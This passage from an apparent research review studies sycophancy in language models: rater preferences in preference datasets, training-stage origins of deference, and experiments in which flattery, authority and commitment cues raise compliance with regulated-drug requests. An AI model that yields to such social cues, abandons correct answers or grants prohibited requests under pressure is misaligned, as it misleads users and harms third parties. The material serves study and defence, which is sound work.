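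Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak because ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets and the overall gaps are modest. They call it localized because it varies widely with the claim and the dataset. Much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate, such as with valid factual claims. For invalid claims about morals or personal conflicts, the gap is large in Chatbot Arena, small in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. If raters simply liked being agreed with, the gap should be clearly positive in all three.

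The figures for single categories are less certain than the overall ones. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons. If half the comparisons are ties, a category of about that size has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the −2.3 could easily be zero or mildly positive, but the +23.4 would still be clearly above zero. Resistance to unwarranted agreement also varies within Community Alignment, where the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1 among American annotators.

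The grader adds some uncertainty. In one check against human labels, it caught every case of inappropriate agreement but also flagged 24 of the 168 responses that people considered fine. The researchers regraded many of the pairs with two other models, and any two graders agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that the two responses tied, only 54 to 61% of the time. But all three graders found a positive overall gap in every dataset, smallest in Community Alignment, so the general pattern doesn't depend on the choice of grader.

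### What a weak preference can do in training

Optimization can amplify a small reward gap, so a weak preference in the labels can still have a strong effect on the model. The overall agreeability gaps are a poor guide to this effect because they include warranted agreement and count ties. The mixed pairs, in which the grader flagged exactly one of the two responses for inappropriate agreement, are a better measure.

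In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response was flagged for inappropriate agreement in 10.9% of all pairs, and only the rejected response was flagged in 8.8%. Raters therefore chose the inappropriate agreement in about 55% of pairs with exactly one flagged response. The share was about 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. The table applies the formula from the parcel example to these figures, again for a model that initially agrees inappropriately 30% of the time.

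| Dataset | Mixed pairs won by inappropriate agreement | Predicted rate at strength 1 | Predicted rate at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 37% | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 35% | 56% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 30% | 32% |

A preference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues reasonably call weak could roughly double the rate of inappropriate agreement under strong optimization. A few lopsided pairs could reverse the result, as in the courier example, so these figures are not forecasts. But if the grader's mistakes are random, they pull the measured shares toward 50%, and the raters' true preference is stronger than it looks.

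A preference limited to certain kinds of prompts can matter for the same reason. If ties are as common for invalid moral claims as in Chatbot Arena overall, voters chose the more validating response in about three-quarters of the pairs that weren't ties. That corresponds to a reward gap of about one point, several times the average. A model trained on those votes might change little on factual questions but become much more willing to tell people who are in the wrong that they are right.

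Raters also dislike being contradicted without cause, which the grader flags separately as inappropriate pushback. In Chatbot Arena, when only one response wrongly challenged the user, voters chose the other response about 74% of the time. The voters were right, but a reward model may learn from such pairs to score disagreement badly in general, even when the user needs correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about datasets with many valid claims, where raters have good reasons to reward agreement but the model may learn to associate agreement more broadly with reward.

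They did not train a model on these labels, so it is still unknown whether the effect occurs in practice. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) use models saved at each stage of training to argue that preference data is probably not the main source of sycophancy. This is compatible with the audits, which measure what raters reward, not where in training models learned to yield.

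### Who labels, and what they are told to judge

The gaps may differ between the three datasets because each was labeled differently. In Chatbot Arena, ordinary users compare responses from two models and usually only have to say which they like better. Someone who asks who was right in a quarrel with their sister also picks the winning answer. HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons come from paid crowdworkers who take the role of a user and choose the more helpful response. Community Alignment's annotators choose among four responses, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that they may be thinking more explicitly about values than someone who votes for a favorite chatbot.

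On invalid moral claims, the gap is largest where the voter has a personal stake. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who label answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, but it is far from proving it, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims and more defensive users than HH-RLHF, and Community Alignment has the most material about users' views of themselves. The two responses in Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models. If the model that writes better answers is also warmer, voters will seem to reward warmth.

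The sharp contrast between the two parts of HH-RLHF suggests that instructions also matter. Anthropic's workers favored responses that accepted the premise when they judged helpfulness and responses that challenged it when they judged harm. The prompts in the two parts are very different, so the instructions can't explain the whole difference, but a developer should not assume that people who reward accommodation in one task will reward it in the other.

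To collect Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to write adversarial prompts that would draw out harmful responses. The workers then marked the more harmful of two responses, and the other became the preferred response in the dataset. As in Chatbot Arena, the person who wrote the prompt also rated the responses, but these workers had no personal use for the harmful answer and were instructed to look for harm.

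Having workers label responses to their own prompts could make raters look more resistant to claimed authority than they otherwise would. A worker who types that they are a police officer knows that this is a trick, but an independent rater who reads the same message does not, and may think that the officer deserves an answer. Self-labeling probably increases the preference for yielding to ordinary requests, but it may reduce that preference for adversarial ones.

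Sharma and colleagues report that Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from human judgments but harmlessness from an AI's judgments. Their findings about that reward model are therefore weak evidence of how human raters would judge responses to a flattering request for something prohibited.

### Prohibited requests with a social cue

None of these audits compares prohibited requests that include flattery or claimed authority with the same requests made plainly. Sharma and colleagues studied beliefs and misconceptions. Cheng and colleagues included prompts designed to elicit harm but did not sort them by tactic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted conversations by the validity and content of the user's claim, the stakes and the user's openness to criticism. Any statement about how well raters resist social framing on safety is therefore an inference from these results.

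The results on user openness are the nearest substitute for data on flattery or claims of rank. The grader rates openness as low if the user is defensive, clearly wants validation or treats the matter as settled, which is a form of social pressure. For valid claims, the preference for agreeable responses was stronger when openness was low in all three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, for example, it was +21.8 points when openness was low and +13.4 when it was high. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the less agreeable response by 3.5 points.

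Voters therefore seem to consider the user's tone, at least on that site. The pattern is less regular for claims that nobody can verify, where the gap rose from +5.3 for open users to +17.2 for defensive ones in Chatbot Arena but fell from +8.4 to +5.6 in HH-RLHF. Defensive and open users also say different things, so tone may not be the cause even where the gap increases.

Raters who soften toward a defensive user might also soften toward a flattering one, in which case they would prefer refusal of a prohibited request by a smaller margin when it includes praise. But raters with clear instructions to look for harm favored pushback by a wide margin, and a written policy might lead them to ignore praise. Neither inference is strong enough to guide a developer's choice of raters, because the first relies on data about claims rather than requests and the second on data that doesn't identify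 the cue.

### An audit that would measure raters' resistance

A direct test would show raters the same pair of responses after different versions of a request. In the shop example, one response would give the customer's address and the other would politely decline. The request would be plain or include praise, a claim to be a police officer, or an appeal to friendship. Each rater should see only one version of a given request, since anyone who saw two would guess the purpose. Several hundred prohibited requests of different kinds would be enough to show whether the result depends on the topic.

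If the refusal is curt and the disclosure is friendly, raters may choose the disclosure for its tone. Both responses should therefore be equally courteous and should read naturally after every version of the request. The requests should also be similar in length, with a neutral sentence in the plain version where the framed version has praise.

The main result would be the share of raters who prefer the disclosure after each version. To estimate the effect on training, the researchers would compare the log-odds of these shares. They would need about 290 judgments of each version for the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 30%, and about 1,100 for an increase from 20% to 25%. They would need more if the same people made several judgments or the same requests were judged more than once.

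The audit should also vary the raters' role. Some could judge responses as the user who wants the address, some could pick the more helpful response, and others could apply a written policy. If only the first two groups are more lenient when the request includes flattery, the developer can solve the problem with better instructions. If the raters applying the policy are too, the developer needs other raters or another source of labels.

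After voting, raters should say whether the policy allows the disclosure and whether they believe the user's claim. A rater who votes for disclosure because they believe the user is a police officer has made a different mistake from one who doubts the claim but finds a refusal rude. Training on how to handle unverified claims could help the first rater but would do little for the second.

Several people should judge each pair of responses, and the researchers should keep the individual votes. If raters prefer the disclosure 20% of the time, everyone may be making an occasional mistake, or one rater in five may consistently disagree with the policy. A majority vote would remove most of the mistakes, but it would also hide the consistent disagreement. A developer would want to examine that disagreement because it might show that the policy is unclear or that some group of raters has a reasonable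 objection to it.

The audit also needs requests that the policy allows, because a rater who always prefers refusal would otherwise look perfectly resistant.

An easier first step would be to search existing data. Anthropic's crowdworkers were trying to get harmful responses, so many of them probably tried praise or false credentials, and an automated classifier could find those prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar on prompts they had written to contain particular tactics. Two automated judges both detected flattery in all 30 flattering prompts they checked, and social authority in all 30 prompts written to use it. But the judges agreed that flattery was the main tactic in only 30% of the flattering prompts, because most prompts combined several tactics. A search could show where raters seem to relax their standards, but because real adversarial prompts are likely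 to be at least as mixed, finding out which cue was responsible would still require matched versions of the same request.

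## Measurements across training stages: where deference comes from

A model may have learned to defer before any rater judged its responses. Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training, which researchers can test to see when deference appears. Some researchers conclude that models learn it from human text during pretraining, while others conclude that it comes from later training. Nearly all of these studies measured agreement with false or contested claims, and very few measured compliance with harmful requests.

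*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute over where sycophancy comes from to 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behavior in pretrained versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and that instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses) increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's models, the pretrained models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

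### Lead, push and flip

Yao and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on how strongly the user's suggestion influences the model, but also on how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They measured the two separately on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities that a model gives to the answer letters:

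lead = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer), with no suggestion in the prompt

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with it

A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's top choice, which requires a push at least as large as the lead. A lead of 1.6 means the model assigns its own answer about five times the probability of the suggested one.

Suppose a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) answers five questions correctly, and further training multiplies each correct answer's lead by four. A user then suggests a wrong answer to each question with a push of 2.

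| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | |
| After the push | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 60% |
| Trained model's lead | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 16.0 | |
| After the push | −0.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 20% |

The trained model changes its answer a third as often as the other model, although the suggestion shifted both equally. The same firmness would also make it more likely to keep a wrong answer when the user is right.

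Real models differ in much the same way. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models developers trained from it. Training after the base stage made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. A single suggestion therefore flipped the trained models less often than their base models, even though it pushed them at least as hard. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models in six families. Yao and colleagues report that it also finds that tuning mainly makes models firmer.

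### Base models already rank sources

Yao and colleagues put one of 40 sentences before each question. The sentences named an answer, but they differed in who the speaker was, how reliable the speaker was and how strongly the speaker put it. One attributed the answer to a professor who specializes in the topic, and another to a stranger who was almost always wrong. A control sentence only mentioned that the answer was among the options.

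The researchers then took ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, and checked whether the same sentence in each comparison influenced the model more both before and after training. It did in 196 of 200 cases across five lineages and four question sets, so base models had already learned roughly which sources to give more weight.

Base models gave only modest extra weight to a professor's statement or the user's own opinion. Either one raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about one unit more than the control sentence did, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After further training, this advantage grew to between two and four units in the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, or 7 to 55 times the odds, but barely changed in models built on Llama 3.1. Pretraining seems to determine which sources models defer to most, but a developer's later choices can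 greatly increase how much they defer.

Even at 70 billion parameters, base models also did not give less weight to a source that the prompt described as unreliable. Only models trained further after pretraining did, and the bigger Qwen models reduced the weight most. Some of the changes after pretraining are therefore improvements, because a model should trust a professor more than someone who is nearly always wrong.

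Studies of models' internals also suggest that later training strengthens features that formed in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found a direction for sycophancy in OLMo 3's activations within the first 0.22% of pretraining that could still steer the finished model. A model can represent a trait without acting on it, so this doesn't show that the early model was sycophantic. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the heads behind agreement with a user's opinion were already active in the base model, but the strongest early ones had more than twice the effect after tuning.

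### Giving up an answer when the user objects

Yao and colleagues got a different result when the suggestion came after the model had answered. When the user said only that they didn't think the answer was right and asked if the model was sure, base models mostly kept their correct answers. On the 20% of questions where they were firmest, they almost never gave in. Trained models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers. Most also gave up some of their firmest ones, and one model gave up about half of them.

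Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. Trained models followed the user's suggestion on 12 to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly when it came with the question, and on 61 to 100% when the user made the same suggestion in reply to the model's answer. All three trained OLMo 2 checkpoints changed all of their firmest answers. The released Qwen2.5 model changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so training does not have to produce this behavior.

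The evidence that deference comes from later training is strongest for the plain objection. When the objection named an alternative answer, the Llama 3.1 base model also changed about half of its answers, regardless of how firm those answers were. The comparison in the usual test also includes only three base models, because the OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

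Preference training did not consistently increase deference. Among the Tülu 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 3.1, the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning deferred most often, and DPO reduced deference. In OLMo 2, from the same institute, deference increased at every stage.

### Why other studies put the origin elsewhere

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that later training largely creates models' susceptibility to misleading cues. They added seven kinds of cue to multiple-choice questions, including a suggested answer and a fake earlier reply by the model. They counted a flip when a model moved from the correct answer to the one the cue favored. The Llama 3.1 base model flipped 11 times, and the tuned version flipped 5,953 times. Three other base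 models also flipped far less than their tuned versions, but the Qwen2.5 base model flipped more than its tuned version. In OLMo 2, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' finding that trained versions of the same models flip less than their base models when a suggestion comes with the question. The raw counts exaggerate the difference, because the base models provided fewer pairs in which the model either kept its correct answer or flipped. But Llama's flip rate is still about 0.3% for the trained version and 47% for the base model.

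The prompt format may explain part of the conflict. Gupta and colleagues added suggested answers to questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They got usable pairs from the Llama base model on 159 questions and from the tuned model on 971. Yao and colleagues found the two models almost equally accurate on MMLU, at 64% and 67%, which suggests that the base model handled Gupta and colleagues' format poorly. A model that picks the same letter whatever the question will look immune to suggestions. Yao and colleagues began every reply with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token, and they got similar results with and without a chat format. Their measurements of base models therefore seem more reliable. Running both sets of prompts on the same checkpoints would settle the matter.

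Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, instead point to preference training as the source of deference. They challenged correct answers to 1,000 MMLU questions in 11 ways, and OLMo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training with DPO. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller change at that stage. Across three model lineages and three tests, the sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

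The table shows how much the results depend on the kind of pressure.

| Study | Model | Pressure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Misleading cue in the prompt | 5% | 58% | — |
| Blank and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | One challenge after the answer | — | 12% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | Rebuttals that escalate to citations | 78% | 61% | 64% |
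| Yang and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | User states an opinion | 72% | 80% | 82% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | Rebuttals that escalate to citations | 59% | 51% | 45% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | User states an opinion | 72% | 85% | 92% |

Supervised fine-tuning made OLMo 3 less likely to give in to rebuttals but more likely to share the user's opinion. The base models gave in to rebuttals at high rates, which differs from Yao and colleagues' result for plain objections. One likely reason is that the rebuttals include arguments and citations, which a base model may treat as evidence.

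The studies agree more on how preference training affects resistance to objections. Yao, Blank and Yang and their respective colleagues all found that it made Tülu 3 give in less and the OLMo model they tested give in more. The difference therefore probably comes from the training data, and Blank and colleagues tested this.

In half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred response came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen3 model. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it on pairs of this kind, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the preferred and rejected labels. Tülu 3's pairs used responses from a varied pool of models, with GPT as the judge. After DPO with responses from the two Qwen3 models instead, Tülu 3 gave in more than twice as often as it had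 before DPO.

An audit of the individual pairs would have missed this. When exactly one response in an OLMo 3 pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so by this measure the labels strongly favored correction. Blank and colleagues used a probe to find and remove up to 60,000 suspect pairs, but the model still gave in just as often. The signal seems to consist of small differences across the whole dataset, so developers need to test both the labels and the models that write the responses.

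The result also weakens the case both for and against human raters. Human raters did not choose between the paired responses that Blank and colleagues describe in either pipeline. Yang and colleagues suggest that human preferences may matter less than developers' choices of data, but a small effect from labels made without human raters is little evidence of what human labels would do.

### When instruction-style data enters

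The line between pretraining and later training is blurry because developers now mix instructions and responses into the later part of pretraining. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They gave each checkpoint a short moral scenario and wrote its first verdict for it, so that all checkpoints started from the same answer. They then compared how often each checkpoint dropped that verdict after an opposing opinion and after a neutral remark.

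In OLMo 3 7B, the opposing opinion initially raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points. The increase grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps of the developers introducing data that included instructions, before supervised fine-tuning began. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, even though the pretraining data also included some instruction-style text. Such data may therefore contribute to the effect without being enough to produce it.

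The researchers supplied the verdicts that the models reversed, and models sometimes dropped those verdicts without any pressure. At one OLMo 3 checkpoint, the neutral remark alone led to a reversal 46% of the time. A base model may defend its own answer to a factual question much better, as Yao and colleagues found.

Huang and Cai also found that models with similar average rates of yielding often yielded in different scenarios, and that each model's pattern formed mostly after pretraining. When they predicted where the final Tülu 3 8B model would yield, using its checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%. A developer who builds on an open base model therefore can't rely on someone else's tests of another model from that base.

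### How models process claimed expertise

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, studied deference to medical rank in three tuned models. They took questions that each model could answer and added a hint that someone favored a particular wrong answer. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The same hint from a first-year medical student had little effect. Mammen and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), and *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes models changing their answers more often as the wording gives a source more authority. Joswin and colleagues tested no base models, so their result fits either account of where the ranking comes from.

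They also trained probes to read the correct answer from a model's activations. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy in the late layers fell from above 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge, but their own example suggests that the knowledge was still available and no longer determined which option Gemma chose. When Gemma reasoned step by step about a diabetic patient, it worked out the correct test results and then chose an option that contradicted them.

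The activation change that a hint caused on a question reproduced 63 to 82% of the flips when added back into the model on the same question. The average change across questions reproduced at most 7%. A developer therefore probably can't remove deference to rank by subtracting one general "authority" signal.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, that claimed expertise hardly matters and that models don't represent it internally. Its users claimed expertise for themselves, whereas Joswin and colleagues' hints came from a third person. A user's own opinion may already sway the model so much that a title adds little. This could matter for claimed authority, because someone who says they are a police officer is vouching for themselves.

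*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it raised deference by up to 9.9 percentage points. Much of what looks like deference to authority occurs even when no authority is cited, so a study without a no-source control would overstate the effect of authority. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models shown only wrong answers abandoned their correct answers on 71% of questions from a harder version of MMLU when the prompt named no source, and on 85% when it attributed the wrong answers to experts.

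### Harmful requests at each stage

Yao and colleagues measured only the letter a model chose on multiple-choice questions, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They did not test refusals, longer replies or models that reason before answering. The studies that disagree with them have broadly the same limits, although Yang and colleagues did judge free-form replies. None of these studies shows when a model learns to grant a harmful request because the user flatters it.

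Training can move compliance with harmful requests and agreement with users in opposite directions. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on two sets of harmful requests. On one set, the base model gave unsafe answers 39% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut that to 3.0% in the ordinary chat version and 8.9% in the version trained to reason at length. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made OLMo 3 more likely to agree with users' opinions, so the stage that taught the model to refuse also seems to have made it more agreeable. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions. Latif and colleagues did not report the stage results separately for plain and framed requests, so the increase could have come from either.

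Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, come closest to the missing study. They tested three Qwen3.5 base models on the same harmful requests with and without a fixed sentence urging compliance. They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of sycophantic responses and ordinary instructions and tested them again. The fine-tuning substantially weakened refusal when the request included the sentence urging compliance.

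Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models learn less sycophancy from the same data. During training, they supplied an internal signal linked to sycophancy, so that the model had less need to produce it itself, and they removed the signal afterward. In the largest model, this cut sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary fine-tuning but increased refusal of plain harmful requests by only 2.1%. Under pressure, a selected checkpoint recovered about 95% of the refusal lost in ordinary fine-tuning. A tendency to please may therefore matter for framed requests even if it has little to do with plain ones. But the training data was designed to be sycophantic and there was no preference stage, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a normal training pipeline.

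A full study would start with a model family whose developer has released checkpoints from every training stage, such as OLMo 3 or Tülu 3. At each stage, researchers would give the model matched plain and framed requests like those in the proposed audit of raters, along with requests that the policy permits. They should also apply the same pressure after the model has refused once, because Yao and colleagues found very different results when pressure came before an answer and when it came after. Base models often ramble instead of refusing or complying, so the clearest comparisons would begin after supervised fine-tuning.

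The lead and push measures would be useful here too, because a small change in percentage points can be a large push. If flattery raises one model's compliance rate from 0.1% to 1%, the push is 2.3 in log-odds, whereas a rise from 30% to 50% in another model is a push of only 0.8. The first model has a larger lead for refusal, but a stronger framing or a little more training might eliminate that lead. Measuring such low rates takes many samples. Latif and colleagues found a rate of 3% after supervised fine-tuning. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6%, researchers would need about 750 independent responses to each version.

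Comparing checkpoints would show when a framing effect appears but not which data caused it. To identify the data, researchers would need to repeat a training stage with one thing about the data changed, as Blank and colleagues did when they swapped the labels.

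## Experiments on finished models: flattery, authority and stated reasons

Tests of finished models can show whether a social cue changes what a model does, but not how the behavior originated. Researchers have run such tests on both prohibited requests and false claims. In one test, Meincke and colleagues asked three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, for help making regulated drugs. The models complied with 35.3% of control prompts and 51.3% of prompts with a persuasion cue.

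The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from three different companies. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance (six), principle of persuasion (seven) and prompt version (two), or 126,000 in all. Another language model rated the responses, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the human check covered 70 conversations and that the compliance rates include partial answers.

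The last column of the table gives the factor by which each cue multiplied the odds of compliance, calculated from the rounded rates.

| Principle | Control | With the cue | Increase (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Liking and flattery | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
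| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Flattery had one of the smallest effects. But the researchers caution against ranking the principles, because the effects depend heavily on wording. They wrote one pair of prompts for each of the seven principles, so the large number of conversations gives precise estimates of the effects of those wordings, but much rougher estimates of the effects of flattery or authority in general.

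The wordings were also not a random sample of what users might try. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models often detect a simple tactic and then comply much less, so the team had to use subtler cues. In some conversations, the model's written reasoning included remarks such as "The user is trying to butter me up". The results show that some social cues work on these models, but a typical attempt at flattery might do nothing or backfire.

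### Why the requests came from a middle band

The researchers started from official US lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals and ran a baseline pilot on every candidate. They then chose one substance from each of six pharmacological categories, using only those for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

In a 2025 study of 28,000 conversations by Meincke and colleagues, persuasion cues raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. GPT-4o mini is an older model that doesn't reason before answering. Half the requests were for the model to insult the user, and half were for instructions for making a regulated drug. The table gives four of the paper's seven persuasion principles.

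| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, with the cue | Drug, control | Drug, with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Liking and flattery | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |

Flattery had almost no room to raise compliance with the drug request because the model already complied 99.9% of the time without it. With the larger GPT-4o, compliance rose in only about half of the conversations. In the rest, the model nearly always complied or nearly always refused, whatever the prompt. Requests that a model sometimes complies with and sometimes refuses leave room for a cue to have a visible effect.

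The choice also makes the average effect larger than it would be for a typical prohibited request. Overall, the cues in the 2026 study multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If they did the same at every starting rate, the increase in percentage points would vary widely:

| Compliance without the cue | Compliance with the cue | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 9.2% | 4.2 |
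| 35.3% | 51.3% | 16.0 |
| 50% | 65.9% | 15.9 |
| 95% | 97.3% | 2.3 |

The 35.3% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often these models comply with prohibited requests, and persuasion can't be expected to add 16 points where refusal is firm. The constant multiplier is also only an assumption, because the study excluded requests that models always refuse. A small increase can still matter. If the shop's assistant gives out a home address in 0.1% of conversations, a cue that raises the rate to 0.2% doubles the leaks.

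### How much depends on the control prompt

In the 2025 study, GPT-4o mini complied with the drug request between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time across the control conditions alone. The request was always the same, but the neutral text around it differed from one persuasion principle to the next. Neutral wording can evidently change the model's behavior as much as a persuasion cue can.

The control rates in the 2026 study range from 19% to 57%. The control for commitment had a compliance rate of 47%, and in the example that Meincke and colleagues published, it is the bare question. The examples for the other principles put the question inside a scene, a message or some other context. Compliance was 26% with the flattering message and 35% with the authority scene. If the examples are representative, both did worse than a plain request, by 21 and 12 points, and only scarcity, social proof and commitment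 did better.

Matched controls are still the right way to isolate a cue, but a developer may also want to know whether the model complies more with users who flatter it than with users who just ask. In this experiment it seems to have complied less, because the text surrounding the praise lowered compliance by more than the praise raised it. Testing every cue against a matched control and the bare request would answer both questions.

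### Comparing the older and newer models

The average increase was about 39 points for GPT-4o mini and 16 points for the three reasoning models. Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more resistant, though not reliably so, and note that GPT-4o mini is smaller and was given one easier request. The two studies also used different cues and scoring. When the researchers repeated the 2025 experiment with three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase for GPT-4o mini was 28 points. The choice of requests could therefore account for close to half of the difference between the two studies.

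They also infer that susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, because cues still worked on models that reason. But they ran all three models only with reasoning enabled. To learn whether reasoning helps, they would also have to run the same model on the same prompts with reasoning turned off.

### Human feedback as an explanation

Meincke and colleagues suggested two causes, human text and raters' taste for polite responses. They presented these as speculation in 2025 and as the most plausible account in 2026. The new experiment can't test either cause, because it included no earlier versions of the three models. A model that had learned deference entirely from human text could produce the same results as one that had learned it from raters.

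The similarity across three companies doesn't help decide between these causes, because all three train on human text and adjust their models afterward. In Dolan's interviews, Meincke and Shapiro said that citing a survey of people made models more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs had no effect. This fits the idea that models reproduce human patterns of deference, but those patterns could come from either the human text or the later adjustment. The result also may not hold generally, since the social-proof cue in the 2025 study cited other language models and raised compliance.

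### Asking for less after a refusal

People are more likely to grant a modest request if they have just refused a larger one from the same person. In the original 1975 field experiment on this "door-in-the-face" effect, compliance rose from 16.7% to 50.0%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the effect on nine models and found that its direction depends on the model.

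The main experiment used 60 small requests, each asking for the model's opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserves a particular criticism. Models often decline such questions, but the answers pose little danger, and Jordan notes that published specifications tell models not to refuse them because of their topic. The results therefore concern reluctance to give opinions, not compliance with harmful requests or agreement with false claims. In the larger request, the user demanded a complete ranking presented as objective fact. Each percentage in the table comes from 600 conversations.

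| Model | Asked directly | After an ordinary question | After refusing the larger request | Change from asking directly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
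| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 (not significant) |

Meincke and colleagues found increases in compliance for all seven principles in three models, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Here none of the three showed a significant gain, and Haiku 4.5 complied about half as often as when asked directly. According to Jordan, the commitment cue in the earlier study had raised GPT-5 mini's non-refusal rate from 32.7% to 65.8%. A model that yields to one human technique may thus be unaffected by another, or comply less.

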